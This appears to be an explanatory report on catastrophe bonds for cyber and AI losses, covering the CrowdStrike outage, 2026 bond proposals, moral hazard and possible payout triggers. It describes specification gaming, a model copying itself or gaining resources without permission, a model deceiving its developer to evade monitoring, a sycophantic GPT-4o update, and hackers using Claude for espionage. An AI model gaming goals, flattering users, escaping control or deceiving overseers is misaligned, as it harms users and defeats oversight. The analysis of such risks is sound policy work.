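On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, and banks and hospitals lost access to their systems. About $589 million of catastrophe bonds covered cyber losses at the time.

Artemis' *CrowdStrike outage*, published the following Monday, reported no notable changes in the bonds' prices on the broker sheets it had seen. This was weak evidence that investors were confident, because brokers had prepared the sheets on Friday afternoon, before anyone could estimate the losses, and Artemis doubted that an investor could have found a buyer. In its quick poll of readers, 55% thought the outage might threaten the bonds but wanted more information, and 22% saw no threat.

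Many cyber policies cover accidental system failures as well as attacks, so the bonds behind them could too. Several investors told Artemis they had assumed that only an attack could cost them money. This mistake is surprising for professional investors because it concerned one of the most basic terms of the contract, and Beazley had spent years educating investors before its first deal.

The losses turned out to be far too small to trigger the bonds. Insurance Insider ILS's *Beazley cyber bond ‘likely’ safe from CrowdStrike loss* (2024) reports that an analyst at the bank Berenberg estimated Beazley's losses at $80 million to $120 million and thought its bonds were unlikely to pay out. Most Rule 144A cyber bonds attach at $500 million or more. Beazley kept its profit forecast unchanged, and in September it sold a $210 million bond, its largest at the time.

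So the episode tested investors' nerve and their knowledge of the contracts, but not the payout process. CrowdStrike issued a fix quickly, and many businesses were running again before their policies' waiting periods ended or soon after. It remains unclear how long a sponsor would need to settle thousands of cyber claims and collect from a bond, or how long investors' money would be tied up. The parametric Cumulus Re bond seemed the least exposed because cloud services had not failed. A bond that covers only cloud outages would not pay out after even a much worse version of the same accident.

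An outage of Microsoft 365 in November 2026 led to a similar discussion. *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026) reports an estimate by the fund manager Euler ILS that the outage would cost cyber insurers between $100 million and $1 billion. The bonds again looked safe, but the tenfold range shows how uncertain the size of a cyber loss is soon after the event.

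### AI-enabled attacks

In 2026 investors began asking whether AI would make large cyberattacks more likely. Much of the discussion concerned Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills. The investment manager Man Group argued that existing bonds should be fairly well protected when such models become widely available, because the bonds cover single events and have high attachment points (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*).

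This is a good argument if AI lets criminals carry out ten times as many ordinary attacks, because insurers will pay for most of them and per-occurrence bonds will pay for none. It is weaker for an attack that uses AI to break into thousands of companies through the same flaw, which is the kind of event these bonds exist to cover. It also doesn't fully apply to Chubb's newer bond, which adds up a year's losses.

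A high attachment point makes a payout rare, but investors also need to know how rare. If better attack tools doubled the chance of a very large event, investors would bear twice the risk for the same premium. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* examines how far an insurer's results could differ from its expectations over a 12-month policy period, but buyers of PoleStar Re 2026-1 took on three years of risk. AI may help defenders as much as attackers, so the probability could also fall, but investors can't use a model built on past incidents to determine which effect will be larger.

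### Who accepted the risk

Pain interviewed people from around 25 organisations in this market and found few buyers. Perhaps 10 to 15 investors took part in the early cyber deals, compared with as many as 30 to 40 for one natural catastrophe bond. A few lead investors bought much of each deal, and some of the others were the investment arms of reinsurers. Many funds had no permission from their clients to buy cyber risk, and those that did buy it demanded a much higher multiple of expected loss than they did for weather risk.

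Some specialists bought no cyber catastrophe bonds. Icosa Investments, a catastrophe bond manager, told Artemis that it stayed out because cyber risk might bring back the correlation with financial markets that its clients were trying to avoid. One study cited by Pain found that past cyber incidents had little lasting effect on US share prices. But none of those incidents was anywhere near large enough to trigger today's bonds, so the study offers little evidence about the larger incidents that worry Icosa.

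Investors who did buy nearly always took on the risk through an insurer. Beazley chooses its customers, sets their premiums and handles their claims, and Beazley or its other reinsurers bear several hundred million dollars of losses from an event before bondholders lose anything. Beazley's staff say that investors wanted reassurance about these arrangements as well as about the models. An insurer that had covered AI losses for several years could offer similar reassurance, but an AI developer or a government would need another way to show investors that it was controlling the risk.

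Investors in Cumulus Re come closest to doing without that reassurance, because the bond's payout does not depend on how well Hannover Re chose its business. They have accepted this for a narrow, measurable failure, and have put up at most $35 million.

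## Proposals for AI catastrophe bonds and the incentives they create

Under two proposals from 2026, an AI developer would sponsor a catastrophe bond itself, without an insurer like Beazley between investors and the risk. Investors would set the price they charged according to how safe they judged the developer to be. This price is meant to make AI safer, and the bond would also provide money after a disaster.

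### A premium tied to a safety index

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose catastrophe bonds for events such as a cyberattack in which an AI system severely damages the power grid. Gabriel Weil is a law professor who studies liability for AI catastrophes. Daniel Reti runs Exona Lab, a startup that measures AI risk, so Reti has a commercial interest in a market that would depend on such measurements.

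The bonds would have the usual catastrophe bond structure, with the developer paying the premium. Reti and Weil think developers might want this protection even though courts have hardly tested their liability. Seven families sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Future claims could be far larger.

The new element is the way the premium would change with the developer's behaviour:

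premium = base rate + surcharge for the developer's safety score

The score would come from a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent assessment of each developer's safety practices and operational controls. The surcharge would vary with the score, so a developer that improved its score would pay less. Reti and Weil compare the index to a credit rating. They expect it to draw on organisations that already test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as METR and Apollo Research. They suggest that an industry consortium or a standards authority could combine the results. Developers would have to publish measures of their risk and submit to outside audits.

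Reti and Weil do not give a formula for the score or the surcharge. Suppose that a developer buys $100 million of cover at a base rate of 8%, and the surcharge ranges from zero for the best score to 6 percentage points for the worst. A developer with the best score would pay $8 million a year, and one with the worst would pay $14 million. Reti and Weil say the leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. Saving up to $6 million a year might pay for a particular security improvement, but it would be unlikely to stop a company from releasing a profitable model.

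The index would also be harder to check than a credit rating. A rating agency can compare its grades with thousands of past defaults, but there have been too few AI disasters to show whether developers with good scores have fewer of them. For years, the index could therefore only measure whether a company follows practices that experts believe are safe.

### A trigger written by the developer

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) focuses on today's AI systems more than on future catastrophes. Its proposed bonds would cover "rogue behaviour", which the paper defines as a documented departure from a system's stated objectives or safety policies that leads to harmful or seriously misleading results. One example is specification gaming, in which a system achieves its literal goal but defeats the purpose. For instance, a program that was supposed to play Tetris like a human paused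 the game forever to avoid losing.

Each developer would write and publish its own trigger before selling the bond. If the trigger is met, the money would go straight from the collateral to the victims. Papyshev and colleagues offer no standard list of triggers because nobody can foresee every way an AI system might misbehave, and a fixed list would soon become outdated. They expect investors to enforce good drafting by demanding a higher return on a badly written bond or refusing to buy it.

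They support the proposal with a small mathematical model. Let Z be the impact of an AI system, where positive values are benefits and negative values are harms. Investors believe that Z follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve similar to the normal one, with mean μ and spread s. The bond has a threshold τ, which is below zero. If Z is at or below τ, investors lose everything. The standard formula for the logistic distribution gives the probability of that:

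p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

An investor with one dollar can buy a safe asset that returns r, say $1.04, or the bond, which returns R if the trigger is not met and nothing if it is. The investor dislikes risk, and the model represents this by giving a final sum w the value 1 − e^(−a × w), where a larger a means a stronger dislike. If the bond were the better choice, more investors would buy it and push its return down, and if it were the worse choice they would sell. In equilibrium the two choices are therefore equally attractive:

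1 − e^(−a × r) = (1 − p) × (1 − e^(−a × R))

Solving for R gives the return that the developer has to offer:

R = r + (1/a) × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p × e^(a × r))]

The second term is the risk premium, which exists only if p is below e^(−a × r). If a payout is more likely than that, no return is high enough to attract buyers.

Papyshev and colleagues derive two propositions from this. One is that R falls as μ rises, so a developer whose system does more good on average pays less. The other is that R rises with s whenever τ is below μ, so a developer also pays less if investors find its system more predictable. (If τ were above μ, a payout would be more likely than not, and few such systems would be on the market.)

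The table works through the formula with invented values, taking a as 1 and r as 1.04.

| | μ | s | τ | Chance of payout | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5 | −10 | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| More beneficial system | 12 | 5 | −10 | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| More predictable system | 10 | 4 | −10 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Stricter trigger | 10 | 5 | −12 | 1.2% | 2.3% |

The last row shows a problem with the proposal. Because the price depends only on the chance of a payout, the developer gets the same discount for making the trigger harder to meet as for improving the system. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to punish triggers that are too narrow or too vague. Vagueness probably would cost the developer something, since investors dislike uncertainty. But a narrow trigger protects investors' money, and in the model it lowers the return they demand. The potential victims, not investors,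 have reason to object, but they have no part in setting the price. The poor countries that the World Bank's pandemic bond was meant to help were in a similar position.

The model also leaves out the cost of safety and the developer's choice of how much to spend on it. It shows that a safer system lowers the premium, but not that the discount is large enough to change what a developer does. It also doesn't account for how the bond could weaken the developer's incentive to invest in safety by relieving it of losses.

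Another limitation is that μ and s describe what investors believe, so a reassuring report would lower the premium as much as a real improvement would, unless someone checks the report. Papyshev and colleagues propose using accredited auditors, who would certify that a developer manages its risks well, without trying to predict disasters. They suggest that a neutral body assign auditors in rotation from an approved pool, that auditors be banned from selling consulting to developers they audit, and that an oversight board review some audits at random.

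Even honest auditors might struggle to estimate s, the single number the model uses for both a system's variability on an ordinary day and its chance of an extreme failure. A developer that makes routine answers more consistent would therefore appear to have made disaster rarer too, though it may not have. A system could answer nearly every question reliably and still have one flaw that attackers can exploit everywhere at once. Papyshev and colleagues note that their propositions do not depend on the logistic curve, but a different curve would not solve this problem if auditors still had to infer rare failures from common ones.

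### Who would sponsor the bond, and who would be paid

Both proposals make the developer the sponsor. Unlike Jamaica, which sponsored an earlier bond against hurricanes and can neither cause nor hide one, a developer builds the system that might cause the disaster, decides when to release it and holds much of the evidence about what went wrong. Two other kinds of sponsor are possible, and each would cover a different loss.

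| | AI developer | Reinsurer | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss covered | Its own liability | Claims on many policies that depend on one model | Emergency response |
| Who receives the money | Victims, or the developer to pay them | The reinsurer | Response agencies |
| Sponsor's control over the risk | High | Low | Some, through regulation |
| Nearest precedent | None close | Cyber bonds | The PEF |

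A developer has a loss to transfer only if the law makes it pay for the harm it causes. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state report about AI policy, that insurance without liability will probably not make companies bear the costs they cause. If a bond with a parametric trigger paid the developer directly, the company could receive millions after a disaster it had caused and later persuade a court that it owed the victims nothing. Paying victims directly, as Papyshev and colleagues propose, avoids this. But a developer would have little reason to pay for such a bond voluntarily unless the payout also reduced what it owed in court.

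Papyshev and colleagues raise the objection that a large developer could instead put its own money in a trust for victims, since a bond that holds collateral for its full value does not spread risk across many policyholders as an insurer does. They answer that the bond's money would be there even if an insurer went bankrupt. A trust would have the same advantage, so the better reason for a bond is that outside investors would have money at risk and a motive to examine the developer.

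Among possible sponsors of an AI catastrophe bond, a reinsurer has the closest precedent. Suppose hundreds of businesses use the same AI model, their insurers have bought cover from one reinsurer, and a defect in the model leads all the businesses to file claims. A bond could reimburse the reinsurer for losses above, say, $500 million, much as Beazley's bonds do for a cyberattack. The reinsurer would bear losses below that amount and could show investors its underwriting record.

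An analysis by Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics highlights AI and supply chains as new routes for systemic risk (Willard, *Interconnected systemic risks highlight need to expand ILS capacity*, 2026). Luca Albertini of the fund manager Leadenhall also sees AI as a new concentration of risk, but thinks investors need suitable fund structures to take it on (Willard, *Deploying ILS capital into cyber, AI, data centres requires right fund structures*, 2026).

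However, reinsurers may have few such losses to transfer. In a 2026 report that proposes shared data, standards and loss models for AI insurance, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, accumulations of risk that they cannot insure, including losses from failures at the companies that supply AI models. A reinsurer's bond would also affect safety only indirectly, because the developer would not be a party to it and would pay no premium. Insurers could charge businesses more for using a riskier model, but there are so few suppliers that many businesses would have little choice of model. On the other hand, the bond would not relieve the developer of any liability, so it would do little to make the developer careless.

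Neither proposal has a public body as sponsor, but the PEF suggests how a publicly sponsored bond might work. A government or an international organisation would pay the premium, and the payout would fund emergency work such as restoring hospital computers or supplying power after an attack on the grid. Such a bond would suit a parametric trigger better than a liability bond would, because it could pay before anyone had established which company was at fault. The PEF's record also suggests that response agencies would need spending plans in advance, and that the sponsor would need to be a body that could not easily borrow the same sum, which makes a poor country a better candidate than the United States.

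The danger is that developers would leave the cost of disasters to the public. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects national compensation funds to produce the worst carelessness of any form of insurance, because they do nothing to control the companies that cause the harm. A public sponsor could reduce this danger by charging developers for the premium and suing them after a payout. Trout (2024) proposed a similar scheme without a bond, in which the government would insure developers and charge them fees based on risk.

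The US terrorism insurance programme offers another way to keep an industry paying. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) explains that insurers pay a deductible and a share of further losses before the government covers most of the rest. If total losses stay below a legal threshold, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later premiums. A government that sponsored an AI bond could pay for it with similar surcharges on developers.

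### How a bond could make a developer less careful

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else will pay for part of the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. A catastrophe bond has the same effect on a sponsor that controls the risk. Any incentive for safety therefore has to come from a premium that rises with the risk, a share of the loss that the sponsor keeps, or conditions it must meet to be covered. Trout lists these among insurers' standard tools, along with monitoring and refusing claims from customers who break the policy's terms.

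How much a developer saves by improving its security depends heavily on the bond's premium. Suppose a wealthy developer would owe $600 million after a disaster that has a 2% chance of happening each year, and better security would cut that chance to 1%. A bond covers $400 million of the loss, and the developer pays the first $200 million. The premium starts at three times the expected loss. The table shows the developer's savings from better security in an average year.

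| | Saving on its own losses | Saving on premium | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bond | $6m | – | $6m |
| Bond with a fixed premium | $2m | $0 | $2m |
| Bond whose premium reflects one-third of the improvement | $2m | $4m | $6m |
| Bond whose premium reflects all of the improvement | $2m | $12m | $14m |

If the security costs $5 million a year, the developer would buy it without a bond but not with a fixed-premium bond. If the bond's premium fully reflected the improvement, the developer would have more reason to buy the security than it would without a bond, because it pays investors $3 for each dollar of expected loss.

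In general, let D be the developer's loss, B the part the bond covers, m the multiple, and k the share of a change in risk that shows up in the premium. If a precaution lowers the chance of disaster by Δp, then

saving without a bond = Δp × D

saving with a bond = Δp × (D − B + k × m × B)

The bond strengthens the incentive only if k is greater than 1/m. The premium therefore has to reflect more than a third of the real change in risk at a multiple of 3, and more than a fifth at a multiple of 5. The Catastrophic Risk Index could be quite inaccurate and still help, as long as it responds to precautions that reduce risk. But if developers could improve their scores through paperwork that left the risk unchanged, k would be close to zero, and the bond would make them less careful than without it.

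The result is different for a developer that could not pay the full $600 million. One with only $200 million in assets would go bankrupt after paying that much, and the victims would bear the rest of the loss. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Without a bond, better security would save it only $2 million a year. A bond covering the other $400 million would leave the developer's own $200 million at risk, so even a fixed premium would not weaken its incentives, and a premium that reflected risk would strengthen them.

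However, that developer would have no financial reason to buy the bond's coverage. At a 2% risk, it would pay $24 million a year to cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Companies with enough assets to worry about the whole claim are more likely to buy coverage voluntarily, and a badly priced bond could make those companies less careful.

Existing insurance has had mixed effects on safety. Trout reviews studies of pollution insurance and finds that cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms less careful, or improved their behaviour only slightly. Cover for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm. Trout also cites a study of US drivers who let insurers monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer.

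These results give some support to basing premiums on monitored behaviour, especially for large losses. But car insurers can compare driving data with millions of accidents, and pollution insurers can set terms for each customer, while bond investors could do neither for a new AI system.

### Who would do the underwriting?

Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds could improve safety by themselves. Developers know far more about their systems than outside investors do, and a bond cannot be sold without a costly assessment. They therefore argue that bonds "cannot substitute for the machinery of standard setting, underwriting, and auditing." They add that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the kind of underwriting the report recommends.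 Weil is also one of the report's many authors, though the report states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

Reti and Weil had accepted much of this six months earlier. Their bonds depend on an index that relies on audits and published risk measures. Papyshev and colleagues likewise treat standard tests and qualified auditors as prerequisites. They would respond to the objection by saying that bonds create demand for these tests, audits and risk measures, because investors would not buy a bond from a developer that refused to disclose its risks. Reti and Weil expect the first bonds to be small and specially negotiated, and the market to grow as the index becomes more credible.

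The cyber market gives more support to Trout and colleagues. Beazley was an established cyber insurer before it sold its first bond, so the business of assessing cyber risk already existed when investors demanded information. A small AI bond might still encourage better audits, provided auditors already knew what to measure.

Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that auditors who depend on developers for repeat business will tend to be lenient, as credit rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. This is awkward for an index that Reti and Weil had earlier compared to a credit rating. Weil's remedy is to have insurers commission the assessments, because insurers lose money if the results are wrong. In 1894, when electricity was new, fire insurers backed the testing body that became Underwriters Laboratories because their own capital was at stake.

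Bond investors could play the same role by paying for the Catastrophic Risk Index themselves. They would have money at risk, already held as collateral. But each investor usually holds a small part of many bonds and would benefit from research that others had paid for. Without a body to collect contributions, they might commission too little research.

Investors also have less power than an insurer once they have bought the bond. Weil notes that an insurer can monitor a customer throughout the policy and require it to fix problems to keep its cover. The insurer can also reassess the price when a developer trains a much larger model or publishes a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it. A bond's contract could raise the surcharge after such events, but investors could not easily add new requirements before the bond matured.

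Strict conditions could also leave victims unpaid. If a developer broke a safety rule and caused a disaster, a contract that cancelled the cover would let investors keep their principal. It would be better to pay the victims anyway and let the vehicle recover the money from the developer. The developer would then still have an incentive to follow the rules, at least up to the value of its assets.

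The main alternative is a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani favour one that would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool safety research. Each developer would have a reason to watch the others because it would help pay for their accidents. Trout and colleagues cite Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual they consider critical to the US nuclear industry's self-regulation. Specialist insurers with outside shareholders can also do this work. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and adjusts premiums according to their findings.

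A mutual could bear the first losses, inspect its members, charge each one according to its risk, and sponsor a bond for losses beyond its own capital. Investors would have a knowledgeable sponsor with money at stake, as they do with Beazley, and developers' incentive to reduce risk would come mainly from the mutual. This seems sounder than either proposal for a bond that a developer sponsors directly, although competing companies would have to show each other, or at least the mutual's staff, how their systems fail.

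### Making developers buy cover

Because judgment-proof developers would not buy enough cover voluntarily, Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could make a minimum amount of catastrophe bond cover a condition of a licence. They compare this to the liability requirements for nuclear plants and offshore drilling. Others would require insurance but not bonds. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory liability insurance for developers, an industry pool for recurring losses, and federal reinsurance for the most extreme ones. Trout prefers a requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages developers to form a mutual insurer. A developer could not meet this requirement with an insurer that it alone owns.

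In the July essay, Weil also calls for compulsory insurance, but doubts that premiums would reflect the most extreme risks, since an insurer would go bankrupt before paying for them. For those risks, Weil suggests government backstops, punitive damages after near misses, and shared residual liability, which would make other developers pay part of what the responsible company could not. A proposal in Lawfare would base each company's share on how risky that company is. Weil's suggestions do not include catastrophe bonds. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, and Weil would amend it to connect those audits to insurance.

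If developers had to hold catastrophe bond cover, the wording of the trigger would matter more. A developer required to hold $500 million of cover would look for the cheapest bond that satisfied the rule, which would usually be the one least likely to pay. Letting each issuer write its own trigger, as Papyshev and colleagues recommend, would let it comply with the law while giving victims almost no protection. The regulator would have to specify which disasters the bond must cover and the severity at which it must pay.

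## Which measurements could trigger payment for an AI disaster

Nobody had issued a catastrophe bond for AI losses by mid-2026. Leung and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an accepted parametric trigger. Their paper, first published that May, compares six ways to cover the failure of an AI model that many businesses depend on. They expect catastrophe bonds to be the fifth to appear, once insurers have enough incident data to define a trigger and enough losses to take the problem seriously.

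A defect in a shared AI model reaches every customer at once, but AI failures have no obvious measure of severity comparable to a hurricane's wind speed. Payment could still depend on any of several measurements, which differ in who publishes them, how soon they are available and how closely they track the loss.

### Hours without a widely used model

A bond could pay if a model is unavailable for long enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish status pages and reports on past failures, so a first estimate of the downtime would be available almost immediately. Outsiders could check that estimate by sending the service a test request every minute and recording how many fail. Hannover Re's cloud-outage bonds already use a similar trigger.

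The length of an outage is a rough guide to its cost because customers can switch to another supplier. Trout and colleagues report that most companies that build applications on these models keep a backup from a different provider. If s is the failed provider's share of the market, b the share of its customers who switch to a working backup, and h the length of the outage, then

average hours lost per business = s × (1 − b) × h

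Two outages of the same length could cause losses that differ more than threefold. If a provider with 30% of the market went down for 60 hours, the average loss across the market would be 18 hours if no customers had a backup and 5.4 hours if 70% did. The calculation agent could measure the length of the outage precisely and estimate the provider's market share, but nobody would know how many customers had backups until they reported what had happened.

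An outage trigger would also miss some of the worst failures. Trout and colleagues note that AI agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong results. If a model gave thousands of businesses bad answers for a week, its status page would show no outage.

A forced withdrawal, for example on a regulator's orders, is easy to date but is a poor measure of harm. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. Any harm happened while the update was live, but a trigger based on its withdrawal would have paid out because OpenAI fixed the problem. Withdrawals can also be nearly harmless if customers get two months' notice.

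A developer that sponsored such a bond could trigger a payout to itself by switching off its own product. This trigger suits a reinsurer that wants cover for many business-interruption claims at once, because a reinsurer could not switch off the product. The contract would probably have to name a provider's service rather than an individual model, since developers replace models faster than a three-year bond matures.

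### Total AI losses across the insurance industry

Reti and Weil suggest a trigger that pays when AI-attributed losses across the whole industry pass a set level. Nobody would have to decide which developer was at fault, and the payout should track insurers' claims more closely than a count of hours would. But developers would share the cost of each other's failures, which weakens each one's incentive to be careful. Reti and Weil think linking premiums to a safety index could offset this.

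No such index of AI losses exists, and whoever compiled one would have to decide which losses to attribute to AI. Leung and colleagues note that the same loss can look like a cyber incident, a technology error, a professional mistake or a crime. If a fake video of a chief executive persuades an employee to transfer money, a special deepfake policy may cover the cost of responding to the incident, while a crime policy may or may not cover the missing money. In their study, three people independently classified 1,430 combinations of threat and insurance product, then met to settle their disagreements. The compiler of an index would have to make similar judgements about real claims, and those judgements could determine whether investors lose their principal.

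The data are also scattered. According to Trout and colleagues, AI companies have detailed records of only their own failures. Academic databases cover more companies but rely on public reports, which are biased and too vague for pricing. Insurers have often kept claims data to themselves to gain an edge over competitors. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared incident database, which would be the obvious basis for an index. The data would still arrive slowly, because lawsuits can take years and useful claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices.

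An index of insured losses would measure the losses insurers cover, which may be very different from the harm AI does. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that matched their list of threats to 3,054 publicly documented incidents between 2024 and 2026. Seven insurance products cover model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but the study found no recorded incidents of it. Only three products cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. If insurers added AI exclusions quickly enough, the index could fall while harm rose. This would matter little to a reinsurer, whose losses would fall too, but it would make the index a poor trigger for a public body that wants to help victims.

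### The thresholds in state law

US states have already put numbers on an AI catastrophe. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), now in force, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The incident has to involve a "frontier model", which means one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the model has to do at least one of the following:

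- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The first version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Some accounts still quote that threshold, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments replaced it with California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency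 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The wording in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is almost identical to California's. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

One advantage of using these thresholds in a bond is that two legislatures have already accepted them. But the laws use them to define a "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material chance of an incident on that scale. A developer could carry that risk for years without an accident. Neither law requires an official to count deaths and announce when the total passes 50. Developers must report harm that results when a catastrophic risk "materializes", but those reports are exempt from public-records laws, and it is unclear whether an incident that killed ten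 people would count as such harm.

Other parts of the definition would be awkward in a bond contract. The damage test covers property, including intangible property, but probably not lost income, so a blackout that cost businesses $5 billion in sales but broke little equipment might not qualify. Neither law defines "serious injury". The computing threshold excludes smaller models, although California's legislature acknowledges that these may pose significant catastrophic risks in future. Outsiders can also only estimate how much computing a developer used. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, which could take years to establish.

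A sponsor could tie the payout to the number of deaths in a defined area over a defined period, which coroners and health agencies can count without knowing anything about AI. The payout should rise in steps, because with a single threshold of more than 50 deaths, the 51st death would decide whether investors lost everything.

### An official declaration

The US terrorism insurance programme pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies that an attack was an act of terrorism. Leung and colleagues describe a similar rule for AI, which would require a government to certify the event and insured losses to pass a threshold. They present it as a trigger for a government backstop, but a bond could use it too.

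A declaration would be simple to apply, since an official has either made one or not. The official could consider evidence that a formula would leave out. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) suggests criteria for a "Critical AI Occurrence", a category meant for assigning legal liability. They include the amount of money lost, the type of technical failure, the type of threat, and whether the event affected something like critical infrastructure.

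Trout's category also includes events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. This makes sense in a liability regime that aims to punish near misses. But investors are unlikely to accept losing their principal because an official thinks a disaster nearly happened, so a bond would need a version of the category limited to actual harm.

Nobody could predict when a declaration would come, or whether it would come at all. The Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism. A government might also hesitate to blame a company that it regards as a national asset or that supplies its armed forces. A government that stood to receive the payout would have the opposite incentive. The World Health Organization's inconsistent use of its emergency declarations suggests that published criteria would not fully solve these problems.

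### A model that copies itself or gains resources

A bond could also pay when an AI system does something dangerous, even if it hasn't yet caused harm. Reti and Weil give the example of an AI that gains access to resources above a certain threshold without human direction. Another trigger could be a model copying itself to a computer outside its developer's control. Triggers like these could release money quickly, while the system could still be contained. As with an Ebola outbreak, that is when the money would do the most good.

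If a bond paid out when an AI agent acquired money without permission, the hard part would be defining permission. Trout and colleagues cite a forecast that AI agents will handle $5 trillion of commerce by 2030. At that volume, agents doing ordinary work would pass almost any dollar threshold every day, so the trigger would have to depend on whether the agent was allowed to have the money. That may be unclear if a user has told the agent to obtain whatever computing power a project needs.

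These measurements are also only weakly linked to loss. Trout and colleagues describe a social network for AI agents on which the agents talked and worked together for at least nine days in a row without human oversight. A trigger based on unsupervised activity might have paid out, though the episode seems to have caused no great loss. Similarly, security researchers found most of the documented vulnerabilities in AI agents before anyone had exploited them at scale. Reti and Weil acknowledge that it is hard to specify which measurable events reliably indicate a catastrophe.

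California's and New York's laws each list four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm, such as a death caused by stolen model weights. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring or controls. It counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A bond that paid out on such deception would need the same exclusion for tests, since developers deliberately look for this behaviour.

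In most cases only the developer would have the evidence. In 2025, Anthropic caught Chinese state-backed hackers using its Claude model for espionage. AI reportedly carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but outsiders could not directly observe the activity behind that estimate. A developer that sponsored a bond with this trigger would therefore be the main source of evidence for its own payout.

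### Physical harm from any cause

The last candidate trigger measures harm without reference to AI. A bond could pay if, for example, two million customers lost electricity for 48 hours, or if more than a certain number of people died in one incident. Utilities and public agencies already collect these figures for other purposes, just as weather and earthquake agencies collect their own data. A preliminary count of customers without power is available within hours, and a reliable death toll within days or weeks.

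The cost is that the bond would also pay for disasters that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose that a country has a 4% chance each year of a blackout large enough to meet the trigger:

| Cause | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| Storms and earthquakes | 3% |
| Equipment faults and attacks without AI | 0.6% |
| AI systems | 0.4% |
| All causes | 4% |

Suppose, for illustration, that a bond covers a total risk of 4%, and nine-tenths of the premium pays for risks other than AI. A safety measure that halved the AI risk would reduce the total to 3.8%. Even if the premium fell in proportion, the discount would be only 5%, so the bond would give developers little incentive to be careful.

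The contract could exclude blackouts that follow a hurricane or earthquake above a certain strength, which other parametric triggers already measure. The total would then fall to 1%, and halving the AI risk would earn a 20% discount. But the bond would not pay for an AI-run attack during a hurricane, and an attacker might choose that moment because the grid would already be weak.

Physical measures also miss much of the economic loss. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including lost economic output, but only about $56 billion of that came directly from deaths and damaged property. This is less of a problem for a government that wants money for rescue work and repairs. It might even prefer a bond that covers every cause, since it has to restore power regardless of what caused the outage.

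### How the six compare

The table shows rough judgements, based on the points above, of how well each candidate meets the five qualities of a good trigger. The parties can write any rule into a contract before a disaster, so the "pre-agreed" column shows how little they would have to decide afterwards. The last column shows how well the trigger would track losses from AI.

| Trigger | Simple | Transparent | Objective | Verifiable | Pre-agreed | Tracks AI losses |
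|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of outage or withdrawal | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Fair |
| Index of AI insurance losses | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good for insurers |
| Harm as defined in state law | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Official declaration | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Model copies itself or gains resources | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor |
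| Physical harm from any cause | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good | Fair |

Outage hours and physical harm work best as triggers, and neither requires anyone to decide whether AI caused a loss elsewhere in the economy. The loss index, the state-law definition and the declaration all require that judgment, which makes them less objective or harder to verify. It therefore makes sense to base a first payment on measured harm and determine the cause later.

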